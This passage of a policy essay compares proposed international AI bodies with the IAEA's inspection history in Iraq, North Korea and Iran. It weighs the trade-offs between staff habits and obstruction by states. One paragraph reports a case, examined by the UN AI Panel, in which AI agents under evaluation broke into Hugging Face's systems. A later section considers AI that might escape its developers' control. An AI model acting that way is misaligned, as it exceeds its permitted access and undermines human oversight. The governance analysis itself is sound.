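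The governments that designed the UN Panel distrusted almost everyone who might influence it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to limit technology companies' influence, although four of the 40 experts work mainly for American ones. They also confined UN staff to administrative support, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money and sometimes give self-serving advice.

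The Panel therefore has more freedom than the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summaries and a full round of reports takes six or seven years. But governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, and the resolution they adopted doesn't specify how the Panel should set its own rules. The experts have to write rules on matters such as conflicts of interest without clear instructions, and a government that dislikes a finding could later dispute the procedure behind it.

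At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, António Guterres asked governments for an international framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### An inspectorate or a joint laboratory

The best-known proposal for a stronger body is an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. OpenAI's leaders suggested one in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). This body would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict the use of unsafe systems. They wanted it to focus on risks to human survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. A narrow mission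 would make failure easier to recognize, but they didn't say who would appoint the inspectors. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, also look to earlier efforts against nuclear weapons and disease.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes leaving more of the work to states. An international body would certify countries whose own regulators met a common standard, and members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries. The body's staff would need less access to companies than IAEA-style inspectors, and the penalty for a bad report would be set in advance.

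Other proposals would have governments do research together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, discusses a safety project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It warns that such a project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them and struggle to get access to the best models. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a joint laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban everywhere else.

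The research group Forethought prefers a different model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Each member's votes depended on its investment, so the United States began with about 61%, and an American company managed the system. At CERN, each member has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. Forethought favors Intelsat partly because the United States could join it without giving up control. In Stone's terms, this model would put the great power's influence in the written rules, so it would have less need to go around them. But the other members would have little protection if the great power used the laboratory for its own ends.

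### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA sweeping powers in Iraq, and its inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Part of the work had gone on at Al Tuwaitha, a research centre where the IAEA had for years been inspecting the three facilities Iraq had declared. The secret laboratories were in other buildings on the same site.

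*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) puts most of the blame on the rules. Iraq's agreement with the IAEA gave the agency the right and the duty to safeguard all nuclear material in the country. But under the agreement's detailed procedures, inspectors could routinely visit only agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. Iraq did not have to report factories that made enrichment equipment, because they held no nuclear material. Nor did it have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it had no firm obligation to disclose several large plants still under construction in 1991.

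*Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) pays more attention to the inspectors' habits. The agreement allowed the IAEA to request a "special inspection" of other places, but staff expected governments to object. Before 1993 the agency had carried out only one, at the request of Romania's government. New staff assumed their job was to check what states had declared. Roger Howsley, who worked for a British nuclear company, once asked his boss why inspectors looked only at declared material, since no cheat would use it. His boss tapped him on the head and told him he would eventually understand. Inspectors with an engineering background were also more comfortable measuring material than guessing what a country might be hiding.

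This fits Barnett and Finnemore's theory well, but governments had helped form those habits. Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the IAEA's safeguards department, recalled that negotiations among member states in 1970 had left something like a "taboo" on looking for secret sites. Governments effectively nominated the inspectors, and staff could not officially use press reports or intelligence in their decisions. Some staff also suspected that if they caught a country cheating, governments or their own managers would press them to ignore it or delay reporting it.

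Member states had never formally agreed to this narrow approach. Findlay recalls in Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) that South Africa proposed limiting inspections to declared material in the early 1970s. The proposal failed because a state could cheat by declaring less. The written mandate stayed broad, but governments discouraged staff from using all of it, and later recruits mistook this restriction for the mandate. Rockwood, a lawyer who joined the IAEA in 1985, found the same mistake even in its legal office.

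Some governments also knew more than the inspectors. Rosenthal and colleagues report that before the war at least one government suspected the Al Tarmiya site, where Iraq was enriching uranium. Others were intercepting equipment bound for Iraq's secret programme and did not give the IAEA this evidence. A tip might not have been enough, because the agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

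The IAEA's inspections in North Korea were close to an experiment. They began in 1992 under the same kind of agreement as in Iraq, but this time the agency set out to test whether the country had declared everything. Its samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, though the country claimed to have done so only once. The United States supplied satellite images of two disguised structures that seemed to hold nuclear waste. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea refused, the agency's Board of Governors declared it in breach of the agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

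The agreement had not changed, so a weak mandate can't fully explain the failure in Iraq. But more than the staff's habits had changed. A government had shared its intelligence, the Board had let the staff use it, and the IAEA had new methods of analysing samples. The suspicious buildings were also near declared facilities, as at Al Tuwaitha. More inquisitive inspectors might have found the work at Al Tuwaitha under the old rules, but they would have had little chance of finding Iraq's remote production plants without wider powers or a government's help.

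IAEA staff found North Korea's violation, but ending it also required states to act, as in the two-step example at the start. China had no veto on the IAEA's Board, so its vote against reporting North Korea to the Security Council did not block the report. In the Security Council, where China did have a veto, members only called on North Korea to comply.

### What the 1997 Additional Protocol changed

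The IAEA fixed some of the rules quickly. From 1992, it asked states to submit designs for new plants much earlier. Other changes needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to add to its existing agreement.

In a booklet of about 2002, the IAEA explained that inspectors, who previously had routine access to only a few strategic points, could now go anywhere on a nuclear site and to other places where nuclear material might be. States also have to report on uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. These powers would have covered the other buildings at Al Tuwaitha. But governments weakened the plan. The IAEA had proposed checking imports and exports of equipment, but the final text requires states to report only exports, and it leaves out goods that also have non-nuclear uses.

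The Protocol changed the mandate, and the inspectors' habits seem to have changed with it. Inspectors now ask whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. Findlay thinks their culture suits their mission better than it used to, but he says nobody knows what staff really believe because nobody has surveyed them properly. He wants outside experts to do so. The IAEA already advises national nuclear agencies to pay attention to their culture when they reorganize.

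Wider powers have not made unwilling governments cooperate. Iran began applying the Protocol in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021 on the orders of its parliament, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in June 2026, a year after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA was still asking the country to account for its enriched uranium and let inspections resume fully. Checking takes time even in states that cooperate. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted in 2026 that the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states with the Protocol, and that it was still working on 63 more.

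An AI inspectorate could repeat the mistake if its mandate covered only models already on sale. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined a case in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. Inspectors limited to models on sale might have had no right to see the tests, just as the IAEA's inspectors had no routine access to the building next door.

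The designers should also not count on correcting a narrow mandate later. It took six years to agree on the Protocol, and Rosenthal and colleagues attribute its success partly to American leadership, shared alarm over Iraq, and Iraq's inability to obstruct the talks after losing a war.

### Remedies that work against each other

If the staff's habits are the main danger, the remedy is to make it harder for them all to overlook the same problem. Outside evaluators can question what insiders take for granted, especially if they review the body's work on a fixed schedule and study successes as well as disasters. An AI body could hire accident investigators, auditors and security specialists alongside machine-learning engineers. It could also protect dissent. Rajan gave a speech about the danger in the banks, but nobody at the IMF had to follow it up. An AI body could let any inspector attach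 a minority opinion to a report and send it to the governing body.

If the main danger is obstruction by states, the body needs ways to act without getting their permission each time. Majority voting would stop one government from blocking a decision. A fee on large AI projects, or government contributions paid several years in advance, would make threats to withhold funds less effective. Direct access to developers' records would mean staff did not have to depend on what a host government chose to tell them. Governments could also agree beforehand on what will happen if inspectors report a violation.

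Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, argues for this last idea in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008). He complains that governments too often wait for a crisis before they act. He wants the Security Council to agree in advance that any state the IAEA finds in breach must accept wider inspections.

Several of these measures would help with one problem and make the other worse.

| Measure | If staff habits are the problem | If state obstruction is the problem |
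|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluation** | Exposes what staff overlook | Gives hostile governments material for attacks |
| **Mixed professions** | Reduces shared blind spots | Changes little |
| **Protected dissent** | Brings bad news to the top | Lets a government quote the one inspector who agrees with it |
| **Majority votes** | Make a bad staff plan easier to pass | Stop one state from blocking action |
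| **Independent funds** | Weaken a reason to listen to critics | Make threats to withhold money less effective |
| **Direct access to information** | Helps only if staff look | Ends dependence on the host government |
| **Preset responses** | Timid staff may avoid the finding that triggers them | Governments can't refuse case by case |

The conflict is greatest over autonomy. Suppose autonomy makes states more likely to agree to act but makes staff complacent, so they ask for action half as often. The numbers below are invented and build on the two-step example, in which staff ask for action in 20% of crises.

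| | Before independence | After independence |
|---|---|---|
| **Obstructive states** | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% |
| **Willing states** | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |

When member states are obstructive, independence doubles the chance that the body acts, even though its staff get worse, but when states are willing, independence cuts that chance by almost half, because the staff still get worse and there was little obstruction to remove. Lall's finding that organizations with more actual autonomy earn better ratings is a reason to lean towards independence. However, his data included no peacekeeping missions, and an AI inspectorate might be more like a peacekeeping mission than a food agency.

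Secrecy raises the same difficulty. Findlay observes that the IAEA's staff protect their freedom partly by telling governments little about how they work, which makes them harder to second-guess. This secrecy also makes it harder for supporters to defend the agency against unfair criticism and for outsiders to notice bad habits.

### What helps under either diagnosis

A more promising measure is to require staff to publish their warnings and governments to answer them. An AI inspectorate could publish an assessment of each leading developer every three months, whether or not it had found anything alarming. The government of the country where the developer is based would then have 30 days to say publicly what it would do, or why it would do nothing.

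Staff could no longer keep quiet because they expected a refusal, as WHO's officials did over Ebola, and governments could not refuse in private or later claim that nobody had told them. Suppose the rule raised the probability that staff ask from 0.2 to 0.6 and the probability that obstructive states agree from 0.1 to 0.2. The body would then act in 12% of crises instead of 2%. If states had been willing all along, agreeing with a probability of 0.8, the change in staff behaviour alone would raise the share from 16% to 48%. The replies would also show whether officials had judged governments correctly.

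The UN Panel already does the first half of this. It named OpenAI in its September brief, which it published as world leaders gathered in New York, but no government has to reply. A duty to reply would not guarantee action. A government can give an empty answer, and Pillay's figures on Sri Lanka did not bring a rescue. A government might also punish inspectors by shutting them out. Inspectors would have to keep some details confidential, because a full account of a dangerous weakness could help someone exploit it.

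False alarms are another drawback. The Panel's preliminary report points out that by the time evidence about an AI risk is clear, it may be too late to act, so inspectors would often have to warn before they were sure. Several levels of alert would help, because staff could report a moderate concern without declaring an emergency, an option WHO did not have in 2014.

Evaluators could also test the inspectorate by asking a cooperative company to hide a known fault in a model and seeing whether inspectors found it. This would give the organization feedback that peacebuilders and development economists rarely get. If the inspectors had full access and still missed the fault, their methods would need attention. If the rules kept them from seeing relevant records they had asked for, the mandate would be to blame. A company that volunteers for such a test is likely to behave better than one with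 something to hide, so a good result would not prove that inspectors could catch a company determined to cheat.

### Great powers as hosts, and companies as culprits

The comparison with the IAEA fails when it comes to which countries must be inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections, but it doesn't require the same of the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers, which are also the Security Council's permanent members. China and Russia accepted only the parts of the Additional Protocol that concerned their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to inspect the United States and China, because most of the leading AI developers are there.

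The governments of Sri Lanka and Myanmar could obstruct UN staff in their countries, while great powers could block action at UN headquarters in New York. With AI, one government could do both, since the United States or China could deny inspectors access to a laboratory and then use its influence to prevent any penalty.

Majority voting would not solve this. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft only affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI. A similar majority could create an inspectorate but could not get inspectors into an American laboratory if the US government objected. Weighted voting like Intelsat's would keep the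 United States in the body but would let it control its own inspection.

Companies are a third group that could be to blame if an international AI body fails, and they had no close counterpart in Rwanda or at Srebrenica. They own the models, know the most about them and employ many of the people an inspectorate would want to hire. In the opening example, action followed in 72% of crises once both the staff and the states had improved. If companies revealed only half of the dangers they knew about, and inspectors had no other way to find them, action would follow in only 36%.

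AI companies disagree about how the technology should be regulated and how fast it should advance. Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes an Associated Press report that the heads of major AI firms asked the UN to regulate the technology in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in the same month some top executives signed an agreement with President Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation. It also reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. A company's public support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an inspector, and the access rules should not depend on its goodwill.

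An AI body could also fall into misplaced neutrality. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) complains that the Panel's preliminary report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who build it. He thinks the experts obscured who is accountable by trying to be neutral, much as UN officials did in 1994 when they described a genocide as a civil war. The Panel's later brief weakens his criticism, because in it the Panel dealt with a named company and questioned how developers train their agents. But the brief followed a public incident, and it would be harder to name a company on suspicion alone.

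An AI inspectorate would probably do better at watching a few large developers than at tracing every copy of the models they make. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks a counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, "Experts assess the possibility of an AI counterpart to the IAEA", 2026). He has a point about finished models, which spread far more easily than uranium because people can copy them. But training the most advanced models still takes large data centres full of specialized chips, which are easier to find than copies of a model.

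### When the danger is that staff will act

An inspectorate fails mainly by missing a problem or keeping quiet about one. A joint laboratory could fail by building a dangerous system, letting someone steal it, or giving the governments that control the laboratory a weapon. The closest precedent among the older cases is the World Bank, which did harm in the Amazon by financing a road.

This reverses some of the earlier advice. A rule that lets any major member block a decision is a useful safeguard when researchers want to switch on a system that might escape their control, even though it is disastrous when civilians need rescue. A laboratory could therefore require broad agreement to begin a risky project and let a small minority, or a single safety officer, halt it. But a member could abuse this power to delay useful research, including research that would make AI safer.

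A second approval helps only if the people who give it have their own information. Suppose the laboratory's staff wrongly judge 10% of dangerous systems to be safe. If outside testers miss 20% of those mistakes, the laboratory will go ahead with 2% of its dangerous systems. If the governing body sees only the staff's test results and accepts them, the figure stays at 10%, however many governments vote. The World Bank's directors were in much the same position when they relied on loan documents written by the staff.

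The laboratory would also need to avoid the Bank's mistake over promotions, because its managers could measure a new model's capabilities but could not count the accidents that careful work had prevented. If the laboratory had a worldwide monopoly, as Hausenloy and his co-authors propose, nobody could compare its safety record with a competitor's.

If governments create an international laboratory to build AI, a separate organization should inspect it, with its own budget and the power to halt the laboratory's work. Governments might prefer to save money by giving both jobs to one organization, but it would then have to report its own failures to the governments that fund it. The IAEA also has two jobs, promoting nuclear energy and policing it, and Findlay notes that some parts of the agency may not regard inspections as its most important job. The conflict would be worse for an AI laboratory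 that inspected itself, because the IAEA does not own the power stations it inspects.
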